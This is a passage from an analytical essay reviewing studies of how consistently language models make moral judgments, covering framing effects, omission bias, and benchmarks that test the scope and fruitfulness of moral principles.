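The wording of the final question may explain more. In one example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" AITA is the forum's abbreviation for "Am I the asshole?", and someone can be at fault without being an asshole, for example by forgetting a friend's birthday. A model could therefore clear the narrator on the first question and assign some blame on the second without changing its view of what happened. This would fit two of the changes seen after the point of view was altered: models blamed everyone more often and one side alone less often.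 It wouldn't explain why they also blamed no one more often.

It is also unclear whether the instructions stayed the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva write in one place that they tailored the prompts to each version's format, and in another that the instructions were identical across conditions. If the instructions changed, the 24.3% mixes the effect of the retelling with that of the new instructions.

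Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that models changed their verdicts most often in cases without a clear culprit. Across all the rewrites, models flipped 54.0% of the time when they had originally found no one at fault and 50.6% when they had blamed everyone, compared with 29.8% when they had blamed the narrator and 8.9% when they had blamed the other party.

These percentages can't all have been calculated on the same basis as the paper's overall flip rate of 12.4%. The models blamed the other party in 55.6% of their original verdicts. Even if the remaining verdicts had flipped only 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would have been about 18%. The paper gives a second figure, 30.2%, for the verdict that no one was at fault. The ranking of the verdicts is probably more reliable than the percentages.

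Better evidence comes from a check on 200 posts that each model judged 15 times without any rewriting. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how spread out the verdicts were by their normalized entropy:

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here K is the number of possible verdicts (five) and p<sub>k</sub> is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The measure is 0 if all the runs give the same verdict and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. If 14 of 15 runs give the same verdict, it is about 0.15, close to DeepSeek V3's average of 0.157. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043.

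Posts with more spread in their verdicts were more likely to have the verdict flip after rewriting. The predicted chance of a flip rose from 15% to 25%, depending on the model, at an entropy of 0.05 to between 35% and 55% at 0.4. The correlations in the body of the paper range from 0.23 to 0.49, though its abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. Either way, much of the instability seems to come from models being uncertain about close cases.

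Flips on close calls are less worrying than random verdicts on clear cases, but they still matter to the person asking. People are presumably also more likely to ask for advice about close calls than about clear ones. Of all the flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame, with the share at only 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen2.5.

In one post, a man's girlfriend, who gets anxious after drinking caffeine, asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. He asked whether she was sure and tried to nudge her out of it, and she felt judged. Three of the four models originally found no one at fault. In one rewrite, he said "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four blamed him.

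This was one of six rewrites meant to sway the verdict by adding something to the post. Together they flipped 10.8% of verdicts. Telling the models that most people thought the narrator had overreacted raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Adding self-justification, which was supposed to help the narrator, also raised that share, by 1.9 points.

These flips aren't clear failures of consistency, because the rewrites added information. Other people's opinions are some evidence, particularly if those people know the couple. A man's confidence that he did nothing wrong may also make a reader trust his account less, but that confidence is a weak reason to reverse the verdict in the cup of tea case.

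Another test is whether models treat like cases alike when the people involved change. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, varying attributes such as race, religion, age, occupation and criminal history. In instant mode, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave different verdicts across versions in three of the ten scenarios, GPT-5.5 in two, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in one each. With thinking switched on, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 also fell to one each.

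Those improvements amount to three scenarios, so they might be due to chance. The measure also doesn't record who got the harsher verdict, and it treats every attribute as irrelevant. That is right for race in almost all of these judgments, but a criminal record for fraud could reasonably matter to whether someone should handle a charity's money.

### Contradictions within one ethical tradition

Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates from zero to 78% when models reason within a single ethical tradition. The 78% comes from one scenario in one tradition. An elderly woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the shop. Three models each answered three questions about this, phrased in terms of duties, giving three pairs of answers per model and nine in all. The researchers judged seven of the nine pairs contradictory. Across all four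 scenarios and three traditions, their tables show 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18%.

Even the 18% may be too high. One of the questions asks whether lying to the mother is morally correct, and another asks whether telling her the truth is. Because these are opposite acts, a consistent model might well answer no to one question and yes to the other.

The worked example from this scenario isn't obviously a contradiction either. Llama-3.1-8B wrote in one answer that the moral correctness of the choice depends on motives and consequences, and in the other that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother from harm. Both could be true. Nokhiz and colleagues conclude that the two statements "do not completely align", which is a much weaker claim than saying they contradict each other.

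In another example, a company has to decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee. In one answer, dismissal may be the only correct choice at a firm that applies its policies without exception, while in the other, the employer must explore alternatives first. To get a contradiction, Nokhiz and colleagues assume that an employer who enforces the policy hasn't explored any alternatives, but an employer could do both.

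The study's design has other limits. The prompts used language meant to suggest a moral tradition but never named one, so a model that mixed duties with consequences wasn't necessarily breaking a commitment it had accepted. All three models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study didn't measure how much answers vary by chance. The results give a reason to look for contradictions in written moral reasoning, but the reported rates are weak evidence of how common they are.

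### Labels, order and instructions

Language models' moral judgments are most clearly inconsistent when the presentation of a dilemma changes but its content does not. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked the public whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They presented each dilemma in 16 formats. Some swapped the order of the two outcomes, some used the labels "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and some changed only punctuation or a few words of the instructions.

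Small models were very inconsistent. When LLaMa2-7B-chat gave a valid answer to the version with letters, it almost always chose "(B)", whichever outcome (B) described. Mistral-7B mostly stuck with the same label, so swapping the two outcomes changed its choice in 78% of dilemmas. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in this part of the study, was more consistent. Changing the punctuation between the instructions and the dilemma altered about 11% of its choices, and switching to letters altered about 20%. But it gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of dilemmas.

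Oh and Demberg infer from this that the models are incapable of moral reasoning in dilemmas. That seems fair for the small models, at least on this task, but it goes too far for Llama-3.1-70B, because its flips depended heavily on what was at stake.

Oh and Demberg also looked at dilemmas in which the two groups differed in only one respect. For each change of format, they checked whether the model gave the same answer to three versions: the original, the changed format with "Case" labels, and the changed format with letters. A model that chose by coin toss would fail this check 75% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B failed it 70% of the time when the groups differed only in gender, and 16% of the time when the choice was between humans and pets. In the gender dilemmas, though, most people would say that a car has no reason to prefer killing a man to killing a woman, and a model forced to choose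 has to pick somehow.

When one group was simply larger than the other, the model failed 22% of the time. Much of this came from one format that listed "Case 2" before "Case 1", which had a failure rate of 73%. The other six formats had failure rates from about 10% to 21%. The model seems to have had a fairly stable preference for saving more lives, but some trouble with labels in an unusual order.

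Sensitivity to labels can also make a model appear to have moral preferences it doesn't have. Oh and Demberg re-examined earlier work by Takemoto, whose program had distributed features unevenly between the two cases. The larger group appeared in Case 1 about three times as often as in Case 2, and so did pets (when the choice was between pets and humans) and men (when it was between men and women). A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to prefer saving larger groups to smaller ones, pets to humans, and men to women. When Oh and Demberg balanced the cases, some models showed almost no preference on several of these features.

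Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the instructions they gave models for judging Reddit posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, flipped 22.5% overall, but 39% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Claude 3.7.

The researchers conclude that the instructions matter more than anything else they varied, but the samples aren't comparable. They tested the instructions on 100 original posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1 had given each of four verdicts equally often. The verdict that the other party was to blame, which is very stable, therefore made up only a quarter of this sample, compared with more than half of the full set. A sample with so many less stable verdicts would show more flips, and more noise, whatever the researchers changed.

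The models' verdicts changed most when they received only the post, without instructions, as an ordinary user might send it. These verdicts differed from the structured ones 55% of the time. In the wider sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models tended to offer sympathy and practical advice.

Some of that 55% comes from labelling. A model assigned a verdict to each free-form answer, and two people who did the same for 100 answers agreed only 66% of the time. But they agreed 89% of the time on whether the answer blamed the narrator, so the fall in blame is probably real. It is also the finding most relevant to ordinary users, who seldom ask a chatbot to choose from a list of verdicts and so may get more comfort and less blame than a model gives in tests.

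Asking for an explanation first is a more substantial change than moving a paragraph of instructions. A person who thinks before answering may reach a different, and possibly better, verdict than one who answers immediately. But the instructions still matter when models reason. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models trained to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and these still changed their verdicts 19.4% of the time.

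The newer models in Madur's test changed fewer of their usual verdicts when he switched thinking on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each changed theirs on 1% of scenarios, GPT-5.5 on 6%, DeepSeek-V3.1 on 8% and Qwen3.5 on 9%. These figures can't be used to rank the models by stability, because some models reasoned at much greater length than others. Claude's reasoning averaged 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) per scenario, and Qwen3.5's averaged 2,639.

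Madur also asked each model to name the ethical framework its answer reflected. That label changed on 9% to 19% of scenarios when thinking was switched on, and for every model it changed more often than the verdict did.

### Inaction and the word "no"

People tend to judge harm from action more harshly than equal harm from inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested whether models do the same and compared them with people. In the first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to a range of models. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set costs and benefits against moral rules.

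The models were more altruistic than the people in the first kind of dilemma and endorsed inaction more strongly in the second. A preregistered second study by Cheung and colleagues, with 490 participants, found the stronger omission bias again. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o leaned towards answering "no", which people didn't do. The phrasing of a question could therefore change these models' decisions even when the physical act stayed the same.

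Unlike a preference for the word "no", a preference for inaction concerns the act itself and can be defended on moral grounds, since many moral traditions hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If a woman asks a model whether she should tell her brother the truth, then asks whether she should keep it from him, and the model answers no both times, she can't follow the advice.

Lee and colleagues point out that this work tested omission bias with only 13 paired dilemmas, while their own test has 218. Each dilemma comes in two versions with the same two possible outcomes. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road, and a friend can kill it humanely. In the first version the friend waits, and the model is asked whether to have him do it. In the second he is about to do it, and the model is asked whether to stop him. Whether or not a model favors killing the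 deer, it should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias and two yeses as action bias.

Among the eight models in the main test, the rate of double noes ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. In each of three model families, the larger model had a lower rate than the smaller one. Rates for five other models ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6, with Grok 4.3 at 12% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%.

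These rates are for dilemmas that Lee and colleagues chose because they were contentious. They had GPT-4.1 mini answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept only the dilemmas on which at least two of the five consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On a random sample of all the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 18% to 8% and Grok 4.3's from 12% to 5%. As with the Reddit posts, the models were less consistent on harder moral questions.

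The test also can't separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, one towards answering "no" and one towards inaction. In both versions of every dilemma, doing nothing means answering "no", so either bias would produce the same score. This may matter, because GPT-4o, the only model in which Cheung and colleagues found no bias towards "no", has the lowest rate of double noes among the five additional models and gave two yeses more often than two noes. Lee and colleagues could fix this by adding versions in which inaction means "yes", for example by asking whether to let the friend carry on.

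Answering no to both questions may also be defensible, since someone could refuse to order the deer's death and still think it isn't their place to stop the friend. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that advises letting surgery go ahead if it is already scheduled, but advises against arranging it if it isn't. They stipulate that the patient's condition and the risks are the same in both cases. Outside a thought experiment, though, a scheduled surgery is a sign that some doctor thought it necessary. Lee and colleagues themselves say that their measure doesn't imply that action is better than inaction, or the reverse.

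They also tried four ways of reducing the bias in the eight main models. Letting a model reason step by step before answering cut double noes from 30% to 14% on average. Consistent answers rose from 64% to 72%, which accounts for about half of that drop, and double yeses increased by the other half. Having the model state a moral principle and then apply it gave 21% double noes and 68% consistent answers.

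That average hides a large increase in Llama-3.1-8B's double noes, which rose from 49% to 90% with the principle-first prompt. Asking a model to imagine the reverse version of the dilemma before answering nearly doubled the average rate of double noes, to 57%. Lee and colleagues suspect that this prompt backfired because it asked for a tentative answer at the start, which the model then defended.

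### Stated values and particular cases

Nunes and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about which moral considerations matter in general and a set of short stories in which someone does something wrong. Both models were reasonably consistent within each, but the abstract values they endorsed in the questionnaire didn't match how they judged the violations in the stories.

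Both models are long out of date, and the charge of hypocrisy is a bit strong. Someone can rate loyalty as highly relevant to morality yet think that a particular disloyal act, such as cheering for a rival team, is trivial. But most of the newer tests compare verdicts only with other verdicts, so they can't show whether a model applies the principles it professes.

### People and newer models

People aren't perfectly consistent either, and a fair standard for models would take that into account. Cheung and colleagues found that people also prefer inaction, but less strongly than models do, and that people don't share the models' preference for answering "no". Research cited by Oh and Demberg found that models changed their answers to survey questions in response to typos and similar noise, which people are known to ignore.

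Other human effects are harder to classify. *A moral Turing test* describes earlier studies in which people were less willing to push someone off a footbridge to save others than to divert a trolley toward one person for the same purpose. Some psychologists treat this as a framing effect, but pushing a person and diverting a trolley are different acts, and many philosophers think the difference matters. If a model judges the two cases differently, it may be copying a human bias or applying a respectable principle.

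Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested only models, so they report no human flip rate to compare with the models' 24.3%. People would probably also change some of their verdicts if the question changed from "Am I the asshole?" to "Am I at fault?" If a fifth of human verdicts changed, the models' flips would look like ordinary sensitivity to what the question means, but if hardly any did, the flips would look much more like a defect. Putting both questions to a panel of volunteers for a few hundred of the posts would be enough to find out.

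Some of the older results apply to current models better than others. LLaMa2's tendency to choose "(B)" regardless of content is a poor guide to any recent large model, since even Llama-3.1-70B had largely lost it. Inconsistency on close calls is more likely to persist. It appeared in all four models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested and in Lee and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3.

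The newer models Madur tested also disagreed with one another mainly on hard cases. All five gave the same instant verdict on 79 of his 100 scenarios, and on the other 21 their agreement was close to chance. Each configuration was largely consistent with itself, changing its verdict across three runs on at most seven of the 100 scenarios. So a user who asks one of these models the same question twice will usually get the same answer, but may well get the opposite answer from a different model if the case is hard.

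## Scope and fruitfulness of moral principles

A moral theory has wide scope if its principles give verdicts on cases that nobody had in mind when the principles were written. Consistency doesn't guarantee wide scope. A chatbot could be consistent about promises between friends but have no principle that applies when a user asks about a promise made by a bank.

A principle yields a verdict on a case only if the verdict follows from the principle together with the facts of the case. "Do what is right" applies to every act, but it has no scope in this sense, because people have to know which acts are right before they can use it. A principle also doesn't gain scope when someone hears about a case involving a bank and adds "and banks too", since it then covers banks only because someone added them.

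Scope is also worth little without acceptable verdicts. "Everything is permissible" yields a verdict on every case.

### Breadth and willingness to answer

Evaluators of language models often measure breadth, which is how many considerations an answer mentions. A chatbot advising the employee who can protect the boss only by lying may bring up honesty, the promise, the colleagues who took the blame, the employee's career and the firm's reputation. That answer is broad, but it may contain no principle that a reader could apply in another workplace. Act-consequentialism makes rightness depend on just one thing, how much good an act produces, yet it has about the widest scope of any moral theory.

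A model's willingness to answer moral questions is different from the scope of its principles. A model that gives a verdict on every question may be repeating what people usually say about similar cases. Another model may decline to discuss assisted dying because its developers told it to, even though its principles settle the case. A model that replies "it depends whether she released you from the promise" has given no verdict, but it has applied a principle and identified the missing fact.

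### A principle about promises

Suppose someone considers promises to drive a friend to the airport or return a friend's book, and concludes that if you deliberately lead someone to count on you to do something, you owe it to them to do it unless they release you. Call this the reliance principle. A rival, the loyalty principle, is that friends owe each other loyalty and that breaking your word to a friend is disloyal. Both principles fit these cases.

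Suppose a furniture company sells a chair with a promise to repair it free for 20 years. In the twelfth year a leg breaks. The manager who approved the promise has retired, and the company has new owners. The loyalty principle doesn't apply, because the customer and the company aren't friends. The reliance principle applies if a company can deliberately lead someone to count on it. Printing a guarantee and using it to sell chairs seems to do that, so the company owes the customer a repair.

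The reliance principle also settles some questions that did not come up in the airport case. The duty stays with the company when the manager retires, because the customer was counting on the company. The customer can release the company from the duty, perhaps in return for a refund.

A software agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, is a harder case. Suppose one that handles a grocer's orders tells a café owner it will hold the last crate of lemons for her until noon, and at eleven another customer offers double the price. If the grocer set up the program to make such commitments, he has deliberately led the café owner to count on him, much as he could have through an assistant, and he owes her the lemons.

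If he told the program never to hold stock and it held some anyway, he didn't deliberately lead her to expect anything, so the reliance principle doesn't bind him. He may still owe her something for using an unreliable program, but that obligation would come from a different principle, about carelessness.

Whether the program itself owes her anything depends on whether a program can deliberately lead someone to count on it. That is a question about minds, which a principle about promises can't settle. Someone could reach a verdict by stretching "deliberately" to cover anything a program outputs, but then the word would no longer mean what it meant in the airport case. Scope therefore comes in degrees, since the reliance principle is enough to decide the case of the company and, given his instructions, that of the grocer, but for the program it only shows what we would need to know.

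### Theories with a limited domain

Some moral theories are meant to cover only part of morality. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Scanlon offers it as an account only of what people owe to each other. Suppose a hiker smashes an ancient rock formation in a desert that nobody else will ever visit. Many people would think this wrong, but it is hard to name anyone the hiker has wronged, and contractualism gives no verdict.

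Kuhn's definitions suggest that contractualism's narrow domain needn't be a defect. He judges a theory's accuracy within its own domain, and he measures its scope by how far it extends beyond the observations it started with. By that measure, contractualism can have a narrow domain and wide scope. A principle that people worked out for neighbours may also apply to companies and governments, and all of those cases concern what people owe each other. A theory's failure to give a verdict is a fault if the case is inside its domain, but only a limit if the case is outside it.

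This defence could excuse almost anything, though. A theorist whose principle had appalling implications for animals could announce afterwards that it was never meant to cover them. Scanlon's restriction is more respectable because the reason for it doesn't depend on awkward cases. He thinks that duties to other people share a basis, the importance of being able to justify one's conduct to them, and conduct can't be justified to an object such as a rock.

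Even a well-motivated limit has drawbacks. A rival theory that does equally well inside the domain and also covers cases outside it is better in that respect. Some cases also cross the boundary. Suppose a mining company has promised jobs to a town and can keep the promise only by blasting the rock formation. Contractualism can explain why the promise matters, but not how much the rock matters in comparison.

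Some philosophers accept that no single theory covers every moral problem. Jason Brennan, for example, defends using different theories for different purposes. People then need a way to decide which theory to use when, and that decision is hard in cases like the mine.

People who ask a chatbot for advice don't limit their questions to one moral domain, so a model that reasons only as a contractualist will sometimes have to say that its principle doesn't cover the question. It would be a mistake for the model to treat the lack of a verdict as permission, as in "nobody could object, so smashing the rock is fine".

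### Tests that reward breadth

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts in moral philosophy write criteria for judging how models reason about 1,000 dilemmas. Some dilemmas come from everyday life, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend cooked. Others put the model in the role of an autonomous AI agent. Each of the 23,018 criteria names one thing that good reasoning about a particular dilemma should include or avoid, and is weighted by importance. Another language model checks which criteria the reasoning meets.

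The largest group of criteria, 39%, concerns identifying the relevant considerations. The 14 models that Chiu and colleagues tested satisfied an average of 53% of these, and 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice. They satisfied 48% of the criteria for logical process, which asks a model to explain how the considerations bear on each other. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for this last figure, which doesn't match the average in its own table.)

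The scores depend partly on how much a model writes. In three of the five model families with several sizes, the smallest model scored highest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models spell out more of their steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* that such scoring can reward a model for listing considerations without integrating them. They add that the length adjustment favours terse answers that hide the reasoning.

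MoReBench can't measure scope, because the experts wrote a separate list of criteria for each dilemma. A model could rely on a principle in one dilemma, contradict it in the next and get full marks for both. MoReBench does measure breadth, which is still useful, and it does so without treating any conclusion as the correct one. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria don't seem to favour either side.

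Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, score breadth directly, along with analytic quality, depth of explanation, consistency and decisiveness. They define breadth as how fully an answer considers different perspectives, stakeholders and ethical principles. Decisiveness, the ability to reach a clear and justified decision quickly, is closer to willingness to answer. They gave seven models six newly written dilemmas, including one about protecting a refugee, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 to 100.

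GPT-4o was one of the seven models it rated, and it ranked itself first. Neuman and colleagues say that other raters produced similar rankings and that GPT-4o had ranked itself lower in earlier comparisons. A bigger problem is that each model's five ratings hardly differ, with at most seven points between the highest and lowest. Greater breadth did not go with less decisiveness, though Neuman and colleagues had thought it might. GPT-4o's five ratings may therefore reflect a single overall impression of each model.

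The audit doesn't measure scope either, but an evaluator could use its materials to do so. In another part of the project, Neuman and colleagues asked the models to describe their ethical guidelines and where their principles come from. The evaluator could check whether a model's stated principles yield its choices in the six new dilemmas.

### Tests that supply the theory

Other researchers give the model a moral theory or a value and ask it to reason from that. Kierans and colleagues call the general task the moral norm problem. Given a question and a moral theory, the model must produce a judgment and a justification that validly derives the judgment from the theory's principles and the morally relevant features of the question. They contrast this with the moral value problem, which is to predict how a given population would answer the question. A model could be good at either task and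 bad at the other.

The scope of a theory T is the range of questions for which a valid justification r exists, excluding the questions T was designed to answer. Scope is therefore a property of the theory, while the norm problem tests a model's skill at using the theory. A model may fail to find a justification because it lacks that skill or because no justification exists.

MoReBench-Theory, a separate set of 150 dilemmas by Chiu and colleagues, has 30 dilemmas for each of five moral theories. Experts wrote the criteria for each dilemma from the standpoint of its assigned theory. This is close to a test of scope, because the dilemmas include cases that Aristotle and Bentham never considered, such as those about AI research agents. The models did best with Kantian deontology (66% on average) and Bentham's act utilitarianism (65%). They did worse with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58%) and David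 Gauthier's contractarianism (57%), which derives morality from what self-interested people would rationally agree to.

Chiu and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen more writing about the first two theories, or that their training may favour those theories. Contractarianism may also yield less on these dilemmas, or its 30 dilemmas may have been harder. The statistical comparison allows for differences between models but apparently not for differences between dilemmas. Some dilemmas may also fall outside the assigned theory's domain, and a fair set of criteria would credit a model for pointing that out.

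*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for artificial moral assistants, systems meant to help people deliberate without deciding for them. A model turns an abstract value into a precept for the situation, then judges whether an action satisfies that precept. In one scenario, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor called Lucas to help them die. The value of sanctity yields the precept that Lucas should uphold the sanctity of life, and helping the patient die contradicts it.

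Galatolo and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested are worse at deriving precepts than at applying them. When the models wrote their own reasoning, Gemma 3 12B succeeded 80% of the time at deriving and 98% at applying, and most of the others showed a similar or larger gap. The smallest Llama model was an exception, succeeding 40% of the time at deriving and 25% at applying. The grades, which a program assigned to this reasoning, matched human labels only 75% of the time on either task, so small differences mean little.

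In another part of the benchmark, models rated reasoning that someone else had written. The gap between deriving and applying principles is weaker evidence here, because models chose among five ratings for deriving and two for applying, so guessing would be right 20% and 50% of the time, respectively.

Applying a precept to an action is part of what scope requires, but in this benchmark the model writes a precept for Lucas's case and applies it only to that case. Galatolo and colleagues intended this, since they follow the particularist idea that precepts should vary with context. Any wider application would have to come from the abstract value, and "sanctity" is so open that one reader could derive a duty to preserve the patient's life and another a duty to honour the patient's last wishes. A tester could measure scope by applying the precept from Lucas's case to a patient who refuses a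 feeding tube.

### Recalling arguments and applying principles

Kierans and colleagues have also begun testing how well models handle moral arguments. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026), a blog post that accompanies their position paper, used arguments from encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Some questions gave the model the premises and asked for the conclusion, and others gave the conclusion and asked for the premises. A typical argument is that if only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guaranteed maximum pleasure while cutting you off from reality, but refusing isn't irrational, so pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

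Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of the model's claims that match the reference argument, with recall, the share of the reference claims that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The scores are low in large part because of how F1 is calculated. Suppose the reference has one conclusion and the model lists four, including that one. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.25, so F1 is only 0.4, even though the instructions asked for every conclusion that the premises support.

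In follow-up tests on five newer models, Kierans and colleagues told the models how many premises to look for, or explained what counts as an argument. Each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the instructions that suited it best, but choosing the best instructions afterwards inflates the scores. A fairer comparison uses one improved set of instructions for all five models, which raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58. Kierans and colleagues conclude that much of the original shortfall came from the output format and the framing of the task.

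In another follow-up, more relevant to scope, the researchers removed the encyclopedia excerpt and left only the premises. Scores barely fell and often rose, and the researchers infer that the models already knew these arguments from training. The test is therefore nearly the opposite of a scope test, because philosophers have discussed its cases for decades. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a good score doesn't show that a model can apply a theory to a new case.

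Some older evidence bears on whether models apply their own general commitments to cases. As the previous section described, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed abstract values that didn't match their judgments of particular stories. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey by the MINT Lab research group at the Australian National University, reports that the abstract values accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in the models' judgments, compared with 17% to 38% for people. But ratings of abstract values aren't principles, and no definite verdict on a case follows from them.

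MINT Lab also describes MoralExceptQA, a 2022 benchmark by Jin and colleagues that is closer in design. It tests whether models can tell when breaking a rule is acceptable, which requires them to understand the rule's purpose and apply it to unusual cases. The models of the time relied heavily on the literal rule and on particular keywords, but this is weak evidence about current models.

### Noticing what matters

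To apply a principle to a new case, a reasoner has to notice the features that make the principle apply. Most test cases come with those features already picked out, as Snoswell and colleagues complain.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models identify the morally relevant features of a situation. In the first of two experiments, six models and some members of the public analysed 12 dilemmas from existing datasets, and about 590 other people compared the analyses in pairs. Four of the models did significantly better than the public at identifying these features, and none did significantly worse. The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant detail surrounding the relevant features. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at this, and none did significantly better.

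The differences are modest. Kilov and colleagues report each model's result as a coefficient β, from which one can work out the chance that a judge prefers the model's analysis to the public's:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, β fell from 0.14 in the first experiment to −0.35 in the second, so its chance of winning a comparison fell from 53% to 41%. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best of several human analyses for each story. The human analyses were therefore better than typical ones, but this doesn't explain the reversal.

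The buried features may be only part of the explanation. The stories in the second experiment were also new, whereas the first set may have been in the models' training data, and the two experiments used different judges. A cleaner design would give models the same new stories with and without the irrelevant detail. Oddly, professional philosophers did no better than the public on any measure. Philosophers may be no better at this, or the judges may have been unable to recognise a better analysis.

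Kilov and colleagues measure moral sensitivity, which a reasoner needs to use a principle of any scope. A model could hold the reliance principle and still fail the café owner because it missed the commitment among hundreds of other orders.

### Testing scope directly

A direct test of scope could combine parts of these designs:

1. Ask a model for verdicts on ordinary cases, such as promises between friends, and for the principle behind them.
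2. Write new cases of a different kind, such as promises by companies and software agents.
3. Give several readers only the principle and the new cases, and ask what verdict follows, allowing "none".
4. Ask the model for its own verdicts on the new cases in a separate conversation, without showing it the principle.

The principle's scope is the share of new cases on which the readers agree when they apply it. If the principle is vague, they will derive different verdicts, and it will get no credit for those cases. Comparing the readers' verdicts with the model's shows whether the principle describes how the model judges new cases. If the readers agree on nine of ten cases but the model matches them on only four, the principle has wide scope but the model doesn't follow it.

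The readers would have to set aside their own opinions about promises, which may be hard. Including a few principles that most people reject would show how well they manage it.

### Fruitfulness

A moral principle is fruitful if it leads people to notice a wrong they had overlooked, or to see what apparently separate wrongs have in common. The principle that sex requires consent led people to notice the wrong of rape within marriage. English law largely exempted husbands from the charge of raping their wives until 1991, but people who already accepted the principle for strangers had a strong argument that the exemption hid a serious wrong. A more general principle of consent connects this wrong to others, because it also helps to explain what is wrong with operating on a patient who has refused surgery, or experimenting on people who don't know they are taking part.

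Scope and fruitfulness are easy to confuse here. The scope of the principle about sex always included marriage, and anyone who asked could have worked out the implications. The principle became fruitful when people did ask and recognized a wrong they had overlooked. A tester can measure scope with a list of new cases, but can't measure fruitfulness the same way, because nobody can list the wrongs that everyone has overlooked.

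Fruitfulness also takes time to establish because a surprising verdict has to hold up. If a scientific theory predicts an unknown phenomenon, scientists can look for it, but a surprising moral verdict may be either a discovery or a reason to reject the principle. In 1972 Peter Singer argued that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. It seems to follow that people in rich countries should give away far more than they do. Philosophers still disagree about whether Singer exposed an enormous overlooked wrong or his principle demands too much.

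The verdict about husbands once seemed absurd to many people too. It now counts as a discovery because people came to find it convincing in its own right, not just because it followed from the principle. Their later agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the verdict is right, since moral opinion can also change for the worse.

None of these tests of AI systems captures fruitfulness, and some of the scoring works against it. MoReBench gives no credit for a consideration that the experts missed. In the argument test by Kierans and colleagues, a sound conclusion that isn't in the reference lowers the model's precision. The people who compared analyses for Kilov and colleagues could reward an unexpected insight, but they judged single stories rather than principles.

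One could train a model only on texts from before a moral change and see whether it draws the later conclusion from principles people already accepted. But reformers usually argue for a change long before most people accept it. John Stuart Mill attacked husbands' legal power over their wives in 1869, so a model trained on nineteenth-century books might repeat his argument instead of reasoning to it.

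It would be more practical to ask current models which overlooked wrongs follow from widely accepted principles, and to have a panel judge the suggestions immediately and again five years later. The later judgments would matter more, because some of the best suggestions might seem absurd at first.

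## Simplicity and the number of moral principles

When philosophers praise a moral theory as simple, they partly mean that it needs few principles. For example, if one principle covers promises by friends, companies and governments, the theory doesn't need three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the fewer epicycles a theory needs, the better, referring to the small extra circles that astronomers added to planetary orbits to match what they saw. But the dispute over Copernicus showed that "simple" has several meanings, and a moral theory can easily be simple in one sense and complicated in another.

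### Four kinds of simplicity

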